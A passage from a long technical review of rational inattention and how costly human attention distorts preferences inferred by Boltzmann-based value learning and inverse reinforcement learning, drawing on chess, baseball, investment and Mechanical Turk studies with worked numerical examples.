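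Howard found little evidence that the measurements undervalue moves that simplify the game. Such moves might be better than Stockfish rates them, because its evaluations don't account for how hard a position is for a human. But captures and checks, two common ways of simplifying the game or limiting the opponent's replies, added almost nothing to the prediction of who would win. A dislike of thinking would make the result more puzzling, because players should then stop sooner. If they enjoyed thinking or wanted to learn, they could think for as long as they liked after the game.

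Howard's test doesn't assume Shannon cost. It allows any information cost that takes the form of time, so it tests optimal attention in a general form. The study doesn't compare costly attention with a logit model. A Boltzmann formula might fit the weak players' moves well or badly, regardless of whether the players spent the right amount of time on them.

### What people will pay for information

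Another way to test whether people allocate attention optimally is to measure how much they would pay for better information. In the earlier example, the employer with 40% good applicants got 0.52 per vacancy, net of the cost of attention. An infallible reference that took no effort to read would raise this to 0.7, so the employer should be willing to pay up to 0.18 for it. If people allocate attention optimally, those with more to gain from information should be willing to pay more for it.

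Two studies cast doubt on whether people allocate attention optimally. La Nauze and Myers (2023), in *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?*, ran an experiment on energy efficiency that compared people's willingness to pay for information with its value to them. Howard describes the two as barely correlated. He also reports that Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Is Attention Produced Rationally?*, found that people undervalue information relative to what rational inattention predicts. These are more demanding tests than studies that only show people looking harder when the stakes rise. But a departure from the rational benchmark doesn't show that people choose according to the logit formula.

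Howard sees a common pattern in these results and the chess study, even though weak chess players spend too much time on information: people adjust their attention in the right direction but not far enough. Laboratory subjects also responded to larger prizes less than Shannon cost predicts. If this is the general pattern, no single correction for "too little attention" will work, because people will look too little when information is especially valuable and too much when it is especially costly.

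Some apparent mistakes may have other causes. Howard cites work by Olafsson and colleagues (2018) on personal finances, which found that some kinds of information affect people's wellbeing directly. Someone who checks a healthy bank balance every day may simply like seeing it. People may also be unable to tell in advance how much effort a problem deserves. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) discusses evidence that people don't seem to set aside effort beforehand when they face a hard choice.

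### Winning moves that are hard to recognise

Howard studied how long people think. Salant and Spenkuch (2024) also used Lichess data in *Complexity and Satisficing*, but they studied which moves people choose. They looked at endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of every legal move under perfect play, so they knew whether each move would win, draw or lose.

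The data cover about 227 million decisions by 237,000 experienced players. In each decision, the player had at least one winning move and at least one that threw the win away. On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves were winning, yet players missed the win 6% of the time. Players went on to win the game 74% of the time after choosing a winning move, compared with 31% after a mistake.

Salant and Spenkuch measured a move's complexity in two ways. Depth is the number of moves to checkmate if the winning side mates as quickly as possible and the losing side holds out as long as possible. Width is the number of replies available to the opponent. To check that these measures capture difficulty, they asked nearly 4,000 online players to judge whether particular moves won, drew or lost. The players were less accurate on moves with greater depth or width.

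Players chose complex winning moves less often. An increase of one standard deviation in depth, or about 18 moves, lowered a winning move's chance of being chosen by 13.9 percentage points, a large drop given that the average was 16.7%. Players chose losing moves more often as the moves became more complex, presumably because the flaws were harder to see.

Plain Boltzmann choice can't explain this if players care only about the result. All winning moves then have the same reward, so a constant β predicts that players choose them equally often. Assuming that players evaluate complex moves more noisily, but still choose whichever move looks best, also makes the wrong prediction. The extra noise sometimes makes a complex winning move look better than it is, so players should choose it more often and the other winning moves less often.

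Salant and Spenkuch propose satisficing with evaluation errors. The player examines moves one at a time, forms a noisy estimate of each, and plays the first whose estimate is high enough. If no estimate is high enough, the player plays the last move examined. In this model, a more complex winning move is more likely to get too low an estimate, so the other winning moves are played more often.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are three winning moves, each with a true value of 1. The player's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a satisficing player accepts any estimate above 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation for move A changes the choices as follows:

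| | Before the change, each move | Move A after the change | Each other move after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the highest estimate | 33% | 40% | 30% |
| Takes the first estimate above 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 36% |

The data match the second row. When one winning move was more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often. This held in positions with ten or fewer legal moves and in games with long time limits, where comparing every move should be easiest. The researchers rejected noisy maximisation for more than 80% of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 recorded decisions.

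Players might avoid deep moves because they want to win quickly. To test this, Salant and Spenkuch compared moves with the same depth but different widths. Players avoided the wider moves, even though these tend to lead to quicker wins because the opponent has more chances to go wrong. The result also held when every winning move was at least 50 moves from checkmate, where players could hardly have ranked the moves by speed.

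This is stronger evidence against noisy maximisation than for rational inattention. Salant and Spenkuch compare satisficing with models in which the player picks the move that looks best, but don't fit a model of costly attention. Stopping at the first good move could be a sensible use of attention, since a player who has found one winning move gains nothing by finding another. But satisficing doesn't require players to set their standards optimally. Shannon cost alone wouldn't explain the results either, because it doesn't depend on how hard it is to tell a winning move from a losing one. It had the same limitation in the laboratory tests with similar numbers of balls.

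An earlier version, *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022), compares players with official titles, such as grandmaster, with other experienced players. The two groups made about the same number of mistakes when there was a winning move with a depth below 30. Titled players did better when every winning move was deeper than that, and extra time reduced their mistakes by more. A single β for each player would miss much of this pattern, because the gap between stronger and weaker players depends on the position and the time available.

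### Fastballs and the logit model

Of these field studies, *Rational Inattention in the Infield* (Bhattacharya and Howard, 2022) deals most directly with the difference between costly attention and logit errors. Before each pitch in baseball, the pitcher secretly chooses between a fastball and a slower or less straight pitch, and the batter tries to anticipate the choice. How well each choice works depends on the score, the inning, the runners on base and much else. The players could in principle take all of this into account, but they have only a few seconds.

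Bhattacharya and Howard studied about 6.9 million Major League Baseball pitches from 2008 to 2017. They measured the reward from a pitch mainly as the change in the team's chance of winning by the end of the batter's turn. Fastballs and other pitches earned different rewards. They would have earned equal rewards in every situation if both players had known the situation perfectly and played the game-theoretic equilibrium, because the pitcher would otherwise have switched to the better pitch.

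Under Matějka and McKay's formula, pitchers should throw more fastballs in situations where fastballs work better, and respond more strongly when λ is lower. Pitchers did throw more fastballs in those situations, and they responded more strongly when attention was probably easier, based on the study's indicators, such as the team's investment in data analysis and the player's age. Play came closer to the equilibrium in situations that mattered more to the game's result.

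A logit model could explain all of this with suitable assumptions about the noise. In game theory, the relevant version is quantal response equilibrium, in which players respond to expected rewards plus random errors. This model makes similar predictions if the errors are smaller for some players and don't grow with the stakes.

The models differ in how they relate choices across situations. Suppose a pitcher throws 60% fastballs in every situation. The plain Boltzmann formula explains this by giving fastballs an advantage of 0.41λ in each one. But a rationally inattentive pitcher with that advantage in every situation would throw only fastballs, because learning the situation would never change the best pitch. This follows from the earlier test for ignored options. If w is the advantage of a fastball and the pitcher uses both kinds of pitch, the averages of exp(w/λ) and exp(−w/λ) over all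 situations must both be at least 1. In the example, the second average is only 0.67.

The pitchers satisfied this condition. Their average rewards from fastballs and other pitches were nearly equal, even though the rewards varied across situations. At the estimated λ, the condition allows only a narrow range of average differences, so the pitchers could easily have failed it. A model with plain logit errors is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it.

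Valuing a win at about $10 million, Bhattacharya and Howard estimate that knowing the situation perfectly would cost a pitcher the equivalent of $9,755 in attention per pitch. The information pitchers actually acquire costs about $233 per pitch. Over the roughly 140 pitches a team throws in a game, that comes to about $33,000, or a third of a percentage point of winning probability. The calculation assumes that attention has a Shannon cost and that opponents wouldn't adapt if a pitcher learned more.

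The test has a limit that matters for value learning. As in the hiring example, a logit model with a separate constant for fastballs would fit the choice frequencies just as well. Bhattacharya and Howard could check the condition on average rewards only because baseball records measure the rewards independently of the pitchers' choices.

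## Recovering preferences from inattentive choices

A value learner has to infer the options' values from people's choices because, unlike the baseball researchers, it has no separate record of those values. If people's errors come from costly attention, a Boltzmann model can fit their choices perfectly and still get the rewards badly wrong. In simple cases the correction is easy, but it needs information that a value learner often lacks.

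### The safe-or-risky example in reverse

In the earlier example, a person with an information cost of 0.5 chooses between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 if good and 0 if bad. Suppose an analyst knows both possible values of the risky option and which risky options were good, but not what the safe option is worth to this person. When 40% of the risky options are good, the person picks the risky option 51.8% of the time if it is good and 12.7% of the time if it is bad.

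An analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice converts these percentages to log odds of 0.073 and −1.927. If v is the value of the safe option, the model requires

β(1 − v) = 0.073 and β(0 − v) = −1.927.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives β = 2, and then v = 0.963. The model fits both percentages exactly, and its β is right in the sense that it equals 1/λ. But its estimate of the safe option's value is nearly twice the true value.

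If 60% of the risky options are good, the same person picks the risky option 87.3% of the time when it is good and 48.2% when it is bad. The analyst again gets β = 2 and a perfect fit, but now estimates v as 0.037. An analyst with data from both settings would notice the contradiction. A machine that chose for this person using the estimate from the first setting alone would take the safe option even if it knew that the risky one had a 95% chance of being good.

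### Subtracting the default

Under rational inattention, the log odds include the default weights, which are just the overall frequencies with which the person picks each option. The analyst can therefore calculate them and take them out:

r(A, s) − r(B, s) = λ × {ln[P(A | s)/P(B | s)] − ln[P(A)/P(B)]},

where P(A) is how often the person picks A overall.

| | 40% of risky options good | 60% of risky options good |
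| --- | --- | --- |
| Log odds of picking a good risky option | 0.073 | 1.927 |
| Log odds of picking a bad risky option | −1.927 | −0.073 |
| Log odds of picking the risky option overall | −0.927 | 0.927 |
| Safe option's value, assuming Boltzmann choice | 0.963 | 0.037 |
| Safe option's value, after the correction | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In both columns, subtracting the third row from the first two leaves log odds of 1 and −1. Multiplying by λ = 0.5 gives reward gaps of 0.5 and −0.5, so the safe option must be worth 0.5.

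Bayes' rule also shows why this works. The corrected log odds equal the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of state s when the person picks A, divided by its probability when they pick B. In the example, the risky option is 73.1% likely to be good when the person takes it and 26.9% likely when they don't, and the logarithm of 0.731/0.269 is 1. Both probabilities stay the same for any prior between 26.9% and 73.1%, so the corrected estimate does too.

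With 1,000 recorded choices at the 40% prior, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. The Boltzmann estimate is off by 0.46 no matter how many choices the analyst collects.

### What the correction needs

First, the analyst has to know the state for every choice, including whether the risky options that the person turned down were good. An analyst who knows only that the person picks the risky option 28.4% of the time can't distinguish them from someone with an information cost of 0.25 and a safe option worth 0.605, who would pick it equally often. Employers rarely learn how good their rejected applicants were, and comparisons of chatbot answers usually come without a record of the state.

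The correction also requires the person's prior to match the actual frequencies, because the default weight averages choices over what the person expects, not over what happens. If the person believes that 40% of the risky options are good when 60% are, they will pick the risky option 36.2% of the time overall. With that figure as the default weight, the correction values the safe option at 0.68 instead of 0.5. An analyst who knew the person's belief could use it to average the choices and get 0.5 again.

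The exact formula assumes Shannon cost. Suppose instead that the cost equals the expected fall in the variance of the person's beliefs, the safe option is worth 0.7, and 60% of the risky options are good. The person then picks a good risky option 47.5% of the time and a bad one 3.8% of the time. A Boltzmann analyst would estimate the safe option's value at 1.03, which is more than the value of a certain success. An analyst who wrongly assumed Shannon cost and applied the correction would estimate 0.76. The wrong correction is much better than none in this case, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

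Finally, the subtraction works only if the person sometimes chooses each option. When only 20% of the risky options are good, this person never picks one, so the log odds are infinite in each state and overall, and their difference is undefined. The test for ignored options still gives a bound. If the analyst knows that λ is 0.5, the safe option must be worth at least 0.41, because the person would have looked if it were worth less.

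Kristensen and Zhu give a formula for the range of values at which a person choosing between two options will sometimes pick each one. If 40% of the risky options are good and the information cost λ is 0.5, the safe option must be worth between 0.21 and 0.63 for this to happen. At λ = 1, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.52. People with a higher information cost are therefore more likely to always pick the same option, and their choices then reveal less about what they value.

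### Bounds without a cost function

An analyst who doubts the Shannon cost assumption can still bound the value of the safe option by assuming only No Improving Action Switches, the condition that people make the best use of whatever they have learned. Someone who takes the risky option when 73.1% sure that it is good expects 0.731 from it, so the safe option is worth at most 0.731. The same person declines the risky option when only 26.9% sure, so the safe option is worth at least 0.269. This range is wide, but it excludes both Boltzmann estimates, 0.963 and 0.037.

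Gualdani and Sinha (2020) take this approach in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, using data in which the researcher may not observe the state. They assume that people share a family of priors, update by Bayes' rule and choose the best option given what they know, but they place no limit on what each person might have learned. For each candidate set of preferences, they use a linear program to check whether some pattern of information could have produced the observed choices. In their simulations, wrong assumptions about what people knew could give estimates far from the truth.

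Gualdani and Sinha applied the method to a survey of voters after the 2017 general election in the United Kingdom. In their model, voters know how far they stand from each party on a few prominent issues, but may be unsure about the candidates' qualities and the parties' positions on more technical matters. Researchers usually assume that voters know all of this. Gualdani and Sinha also tried assuming that voters know nothing about the uncertain part. Several conclusions that held under one of these assumptions were no longer clear without either. The main drawback of bounds is that, while they avoid a false answer, they may leave the question open.

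### What other knowledge adds

How much more an analyst can recover depends on what else they know. In each row of this table, the analyst already knows the states, the choice frequencies and the prior.

| Extra knowledge or data | What the analyst can recover |
| --- | --- |
| Rewards in several environments | Bounds on the cost of attention |
| The cost function | Differences in reward between options in each state |
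| Several environments, but neither the rewards nor the cost function | Joint restrictions on rewards and costs |

The first row is the setting of Caplin and Dean's laboratory tests. Suppose half of the risky options are good. In the first environment, being right is worth 0.5 more than being wrong, and the person in the example makes the right choice 73.1% of the time. In a second environment, all the rewards are twice as large, so being right is worth 1 more than being wrong, and the person is right 88.1% of the time.

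As in the ball experiment, the gap in accuracy bounds the extra cost of the closer look in the second environment. The extra 0.150 of accuracy wasn't worth the effort in the first environment, so it must cost at least 0.150 × 0.5, or 0.075. It was worth the effort in the second, so it costs at most 0.150. Under Shannon cost with λ = 0.5, it costs 0.108.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) extend such bounds to ways of paying attention that the person never used. For each environment, they calculate the lowest cost at which the person would have no reason to switch to a given way, then take the highest of these costs. In the example, perfect accuracy must cost at least 0.194 more than the first look, and the true difference under Shannon cost is 0.291. The cost function they reconstruct is only one of many that would explain the same choices. They also show that the conditions are closely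 related to an older test in economics of whether a shopper's purchases at different prices are consistent with any stable set of preferences.

### When the cost function is known

A value learner is more interested in the second row. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, show that if the cost function is known and sufficiently smooth, choices from a single menu reveal the rewards up to one unknown number per state. The person has to choose every option at least occasionally in every state. For Shannon cost, their result becomes

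r(i, s) = λ ln[posterior(s | i)/prior(s)] + m(s),

where posterior(s | i) is the probability of state s given that the person chose option i. This is the earlier condition for the best choice probabilities, solved for the reward.

The unknown number m(s) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best in a given state. An analyst who only wants to predict choices can ignore it, but it matters if a machine can change the state. An employer's decisions may show that they want to hire good applicants and reject bad ones, but not how much they would benefit from a better pool of applicants. Boltzmann choice also leaves m(s) unknown. In the safe-or-risky example, the analyst could set the safe option's value at exactly 0.5 only because they already knew the risky option's value in each state.

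If the person never picks an option, the equation becomes an inequality. In the earlier investment example, an investor who can bet against the company never holds cash. An analyst who knew λ and the other payoffs could then infer only that cash is worth at most 0.69.

Lipnowski and Ravid also prove that, for almost any cost function and any pattern of choices that function allows, some set of rewards makes a nearly identical pattern optimal. So if the rewards are unknown, choices from one menu can't show that the analyst has assumed the wrong cost function. This result is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem but narrower, and it holds even when the analyst has fixed the planner.

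Observing a person's choices from more than one menu helps. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, under somewhat stronger conditions, choices from one menu usually determine what the person will choose from any smaller menu made from the same options. An analyst can infer rewards from the full menu, remove an option, and see whether the person behaves as predicted. This test seems especially useful for value learning because it doesn't require knowing the rewards in advance.

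### When neither is known

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) treats both the rewards and the attention costs as unknown. The analyst observes an agent in at least two environments that share a prior and a cost function but have different rewards. A computer then searches for rewards and costs that satisfy No Improving Action Switches in each environment and an attention inequality for each pair of environments.

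To see how much this can reveal, suppose the analyst in the example doesn't know the rewards. Write G1 and G2 for how much better it is to be right than wrong in the two environments. The earlier reasoning then gives

0.150 × G1 ≤ extra cost of the closer look ≤ 0.150 × G2.

It follows that G2 is at least as large as G1, but we can't tell how much larger. If we assume Shannon cost, G2 must be exactly twice G1, because the log odds of being right are 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. Much of the precision in an estimated reward therefore comes from the assumed cost function.

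Even this small problem has ten unknowns and only six inequalities. The inequalities always hold if every option is worth the same and the attention cost is zero. Krishnamurthy rules out this solution by requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin, but the analyst has to choose the margin. He acknowledges that the test loses specificity when both the rewards and the attention costs are unknown. With only one environment, the conditions don't restrict the attention cost.

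### Inverse reinforcement learning for inattentive agents

Krishnamurthy came to this problem partly through engineering, and one of his examples is inferring the goal of an adversary's radar from how it adapts its signals. He extends the method to agents who gather evidence one observation at a time and decide when to stop. The analyst knows the true state and the final decision, but not what the agent observed or how long it kept looking. Krishnamurthy shows that the same inequalities apply, with the expected cost of continuing to gather evidence in place of the attention cost. For a detector choosing between two hypotheses, the inequalities restrict how bad each kind of mistake can be. Not needing to know how long the agent looked is convenient for studying people, because records of their choices often leave this out.

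He also mentions work with a social networking company that wanted to predict how users would feel about YouTube videos. To apply the inequalities there, an analyst has to decide what counts as a video's state and find groups of videos for which users have the same prior but different rewards. Both are easier to defend in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets them.

*Inverse rational inattention* (Zhu, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Boston University, applies the idea to automated investment advice. Such services usually ask new clients to complete a risk questionnaire. But two people may understand "high risk aversion" differently, and their answers may not match how they invest. Clients of one large service had an average of 14 years of investment experience before they joined, so their past trades might be a better guide.

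Inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes that the person can see the state. But an investor often can't tell whether the market is in a good or bad phase without research. Zhu therefore models the investor as rationally inattentive and looks for the utility function that best explains the trades. For the one-period version, Zhu's thesis shows that this function is unique up to changes that don't affect behaviour. It also provides algorithms for problems with one or several periods.

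Zhu tested the method on investors who balance average return against risk, and on investors saving for a target date. Zhu reports that it recovered the intended preferences very well in both cases. Because Zhu specified those preferences in advance, the tests show that the method can work when the model is right, but not that real investors pay attention in this way.

### When the person's beliefs are unknown

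The correction depends on the prior, which analysts often have to guess. Kristensen and Zhu (a different Zhu) study what choices reveal when the prior may be both unknown and wrong. They divide each option's reward into a part the person already knows, such as the effect of its price, and a part the person has to learn. The analyst observes the characteristics behind both parts but doesn't know how much the person values them.

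The information cost is the easiest thing to recover. In the safe-or-risky example, the log odds of picking the risky option are 2 higher when it is good than when it is bad, and its payoff is 1 higher, so λ is 1/2 whatever the person believed beforehand. Kristensen and Zhu prove that if there are at least three options and their characteristics vary enough, an analyst who has fixed a scale and a zero point can also use choices to recover how the person values the part they have to learn. This holds even if the person's prior is wrong and the analyst doesn't know it.

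The part that the person already knows is much harder. In the example, the safe option's value and the default weight both shift the log odds by the same amount in every state. An analyst who sees only the total shift can't separate them. The same choice rates of 51.8% and 12.7% therefore fit several combinations of values and beliefs:

| Share of risky options that the person thinks are good | Value of the safe option that fits | Picks a good risky option after the safe one gains 0.1 |
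| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.29 | 12% |
| 40% | 0.50 | 17% |
| 60% | 0.68 | 6% |

If the analyst knows nothing about the person's beliefs, the safe option could be worth anything between 0 and 1. Even the Boltzmann estimate of 0.963 would be right for someone who thought about 95% of the risky options were good. So when beliefs are unknown, the features whose value is hardest for the analyst to infer are the ones people can see without effort.

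The last column shows what happens when the analyst raises the safe option's value by 0.1 and informs each person of the change. The three people in the table, who behaved identically before, now pick good risky options at different rates, so the analyst can tell them apart. Kristensen and Zhu prove a more general result. If the known part of the reward has a simple additive form, and the analyst can fix its scale separately for each option, then choices reveal both the known part and the prior. In the example, fixing the scale means knowing that a bonus of 0.1 is worth 0.1 to the person.

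These results weaken if people also differ in ways the analyst can't observe. Choices still reveal how people value the part of the reward they have to learn, but recovering the information cost requires knowing something about its form in advance. To recover the known part, Kristensen and Zhu must assume that people's beliefs are correct in certain respects, or at least close to the truth. They could not prove that the known part is recoverable when the prior is completely unknown. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much data these methods would need.

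### Estimating attention costs from market shares

Wang deals with data in which the analyst never sees the state at all, only the share of people who accept an offer. His model is easiest to explain with workers deciding whether to take a job. A worker's payoff from the job is

α + δ × wage + suitability.

Suitability varies between workers, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Workers know the distribution, but have to make an effort to find out how well a particular job suits them. The analyst sees the wage, the job description and the share of workers who accept.

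Wang assumes that workers face a Shannon information cost and have correct beliefs about the distribution of suitability, which must not depend on the wage or the description. The description can change how hard it is to judge the job, but not the part of the payoff that workers already know. Wages must vary enough, and the information cost must be close to zero for some descriptions. Wang proves that, under these assumptions, the shares identify α, δ, the information cost for each description and the whole distribution of suitability. He doesn't assume a particular form for that distribution or for the way the cost varies with the description.

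The proof treats the share of workers who accept at each wage as though it came from a spread of reservation wages, the lowest wages that different workers would take. If information is free, the variance of these reservation wages is 1/δ². Costly information makes the variance smaller, because workers who haven't found out whether a job suits them rely more on the wage. For a description x and positive δ, the relationship is

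δ² V(x) + 2δ λ(x) C(x) = 1.

Here V(x) is the variance of the reservation wages, and C(x) is their covariance with the log odds of acceptance at those wages. The analyst can calculate both from the shares. The variance is largest for descriptions whose information cost is close to zero, which gives δ. The equation then gives the information cost for every other description. The remaining term is the sum of suitability and noise of a known form, and removing the noise gives the distribution of suitability.

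An analyst who ignores inattention can overestimate how much workers care about pay. Suppose a job has a suitability of +1 for half of the workers and −1 for the other half, with α = 0 and δ = 1. A wage of 0 is the wage at which the average worker breaks even. If information is free, half of the workers accept at any wage between −1 and 1. With an information cost of 1, nobody accepts below −0.43 and everyone accepts above 0.43. An analyst who assumes that workers know how well the job suits them would infer from this narrower range that δ is about 3.7, and so conclude that workers care nearly four times as much about pay, relative to suitability, as they really do.

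Wang applied the model to 137 postings for short tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk from the summer of 2017. The postings form 35 groups of similar tasks at different rewards. He sorted them by whether the description specified the task, the amount of work, both or neither, and estimated an information cost for each category:

| Description | Postings | Estimated information cost | 95% confidence interval |
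| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and amount of work | 29 | 0.0033 | 0 to 8 |
| Task only | 83 | 0.0164 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Amount of work only | 9 | 0.0079 | 0 to 2.11 |
| Neither | 16 | 0.0134 | 0 to 8 |

The most specific descriptions have the lowest estimate, as one would expect. But the intervals all include zero and are too wide to rank the categories. The shares are also uncertain because Wang had no count of how many workers saw each posting, so he assumed a fixed rate of arrivals for each task on offer.

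Taken at face value, the estimates imply that removing the information cost would raise the average chance that a worker takes a task from 2.6% to 12.9%. Doubling the reward would raise that chance by a relative 22% at the estimated information costs, but by only 2.6% if information were free. Pay changes fewer decisions once workers can easily tell which tasks suit them. The confidence interval for the effect of free information runs from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 14.9, so even its direction is uncertain.

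Wang re-estimated his own model with suitability restricted to a Cardell distribution, which Brown and Jeon used in their study of health insurance, rather than comparing these results with an ordinary logit model. The restricted model puts the information cost at zero for all four categories, which means that workers already know how well each task suits them. It predicts that doubling the reward would raise the chance of taking a task by 14.5% instead of 22%. The flexible version fits the shares with an average squared error about 70% lower, but it has more freedom to fit them, and Wang notes that the comparison is not a formal test. With these data, whether workers seem inattentive depends on what the analyst assumes about their tastes.

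## How much a wrong model of error distorts learned rewards

In the safe-or-risky example, assuming Boltzmann choice nearly doubled the inferred value of the safe option. To see how large such mistakes are in general, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have varied the error model and measured the inferred reward. Most of their experiments concern planning errors, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and none focuses on rational inattention, but several of the results also apply to it.

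Most of these researchers simulate people, for a reason Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give in *Human irrationality*. To check an inferred reward, an experimenter needs to know the true one. Inferring a real person's true reward from their behaviour or answers requires an error model, and the error model is what is in question. With a simulated person, the experimenter knows the true reward because they chose it.

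### When a wrong model does little harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a way to find which wrong models are harmless. It assumes that the learner has unlimited data and settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its error model were true. The learned reward function counts as good enough if it implies the same best behaviour as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

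According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a wrong β passes even the stricter test, because with unlimited data it only rescales the rewards. Other errors are more serious. According to the summary in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice passes the weaker test, correctly identifying the best behaviour, only if people take the best action more often than any other.

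A Boltzmann learner assumes that people usually pick the better option, but inattentive people often don't. In the safe-or-risky example, the person usually picks correctly both when the risky option is good and when it is bad only if between 39% and 61% of the risky options are good. If 30% are good, the person takes just 16% of the good ones. From those choices, a Boltzmann learner would infer that the safe option is worth 1.82, far more than a certain success.

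Passing the weaker test is also not enough for a machine that has to act in new situations. At 40%, the Boltzmann learner correctly ranks a good risky option above the safe one but would still turn down a 95% chance of success.

### Informative mistakes

Planning algorithms usually value a situation by adding the immediate reward of the best action to the discounted value of what follows. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this rule at a time to simulate people with different biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, expecting good outcomes too often, overestimating their control over chance events, or feeling losses more than gains. In one set of problems, the learner had to identify the true reward function from 64 candidates. It was scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one, so lower was better. A learner that ignored the data and treated all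 64 as equally likely would score about 4.2.

When the learner knew the exact bias, people who made mistakes were often more informative than perfectly rational ones. This held at some strength of bias for seven of the eight kinds of error, but not for the one that includes loss aversion.

A simulation of drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four sets of preferences, shows how this can happen. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information about their preferences, out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner gained 0.70 nats.

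Inattention can be informative in the same way. Someone who always knew which risky options were good would reveal only that the safe option is worth between 0 and 1. An inattentive person's mistakes reveal the safe option's exact value if the learner knows how that person's attention works.

The advantage disappears when the learner has the wrong model of error. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann choice for people with other biases, it could do worse than if it had ignored the data. The damage was much larger than any difference between the biases. For example, a short-sighted person on a grid may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to plan for. A Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

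The model of error didn't have to be exact to help. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. The same was true of a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too heavily. This is encouraging for rational inattention, because nobody is sure which information cost is right. In the earlier example with a different cost function, wrongly assuming Shannon cost also did much less harm than assuming Boltzmann choice.

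### What fitting β repairs

Chan and colleagues' Boltzmann learner used a fixed β of 10, so some of the harm may have come from assuming too little noise. If a person picks an option worth 1 less than the only alternative, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is 27% at β = 1 but less than 0.005% at β = 10. A learner that assumes β = 10 can therefore almost rule out the true reward function after a single mistake.

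Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is among the best-fitting reward functions at any β, and a low β only makes the learner less confident.

They also tested whether fitting β to each person helps. In a calibration phase, simulated people pursued four known reward functions and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The learner chose the β that best explained this feedback, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces. For people whose errors were Boltzmann noise, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. It beat the default of 1 for people who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. For these people, a learner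 given the actual bias often did much better than one using the fitted β. For over-optimistic people, fitting β didn't help.

Seven real people then took part in a study with assigned reward functions. Slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give, and the fitted β led to better inferences from them than the default did. Comparisons were easy, people answered them almost perfectly, and fitting β made little difference. The method assumes that people can pursue an assigned reward as though it were their own.

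Calibrating β on choices with known rewards wouldn't fix the error in the safe-or-risky example. When 40% of risky options are good, the person chooses correctly 73.1% of the time overall, so the learner would estimate β as 2 and again value the safe option at 0.963. The learner's model omits the default weight, and no value of β can make up for that.

### Whether a better model gives a better reward

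No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small improvements in the model reliably improve the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case they don't, at least for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, in every state and under every reward function, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This person differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, which seems right, since a real person's quirks don't depend on which actions a researcher will record.

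They also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose the reward depends on some unknown parameters, and that the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards as those parameters change, with curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's when both have the true reward. Because the error on the left is squared, halving the model error lowers the guaranteed limit on the error itself by only about 29%.

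Roughly, the curvature condition means that if increasing a reward makes an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a small grid where moving up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not in between.

Rational inattention is another exception. If 40% of risky options are good, a person with λ = 0.5 stops considering them once the safe option is worth more than 0.63. Above that value, improving the safe option doesn't change the person's choices, so the curve is flat and the guarantee doesn't apply.

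In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident people, the error in the learned reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how the spacecraft flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program trained to imitate their pooled flights stood in for the human, and the learner's model was a mixture of this program and a near-optimal pilot. The learner located the pad more accurately when the mixture contained more of the human program.

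That is only partly reassuring, because mixing in more of the truth is about the smoothest way to improve a model. A researcher who corrects one bias and leaves another in place may not see the same steady progress.

### Learning the errors from data

A learner could try to infer a person's biases instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to plan the way a person does, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce that person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues either gave the learner some tasks with known rewards or assumed that people were close to optimal.

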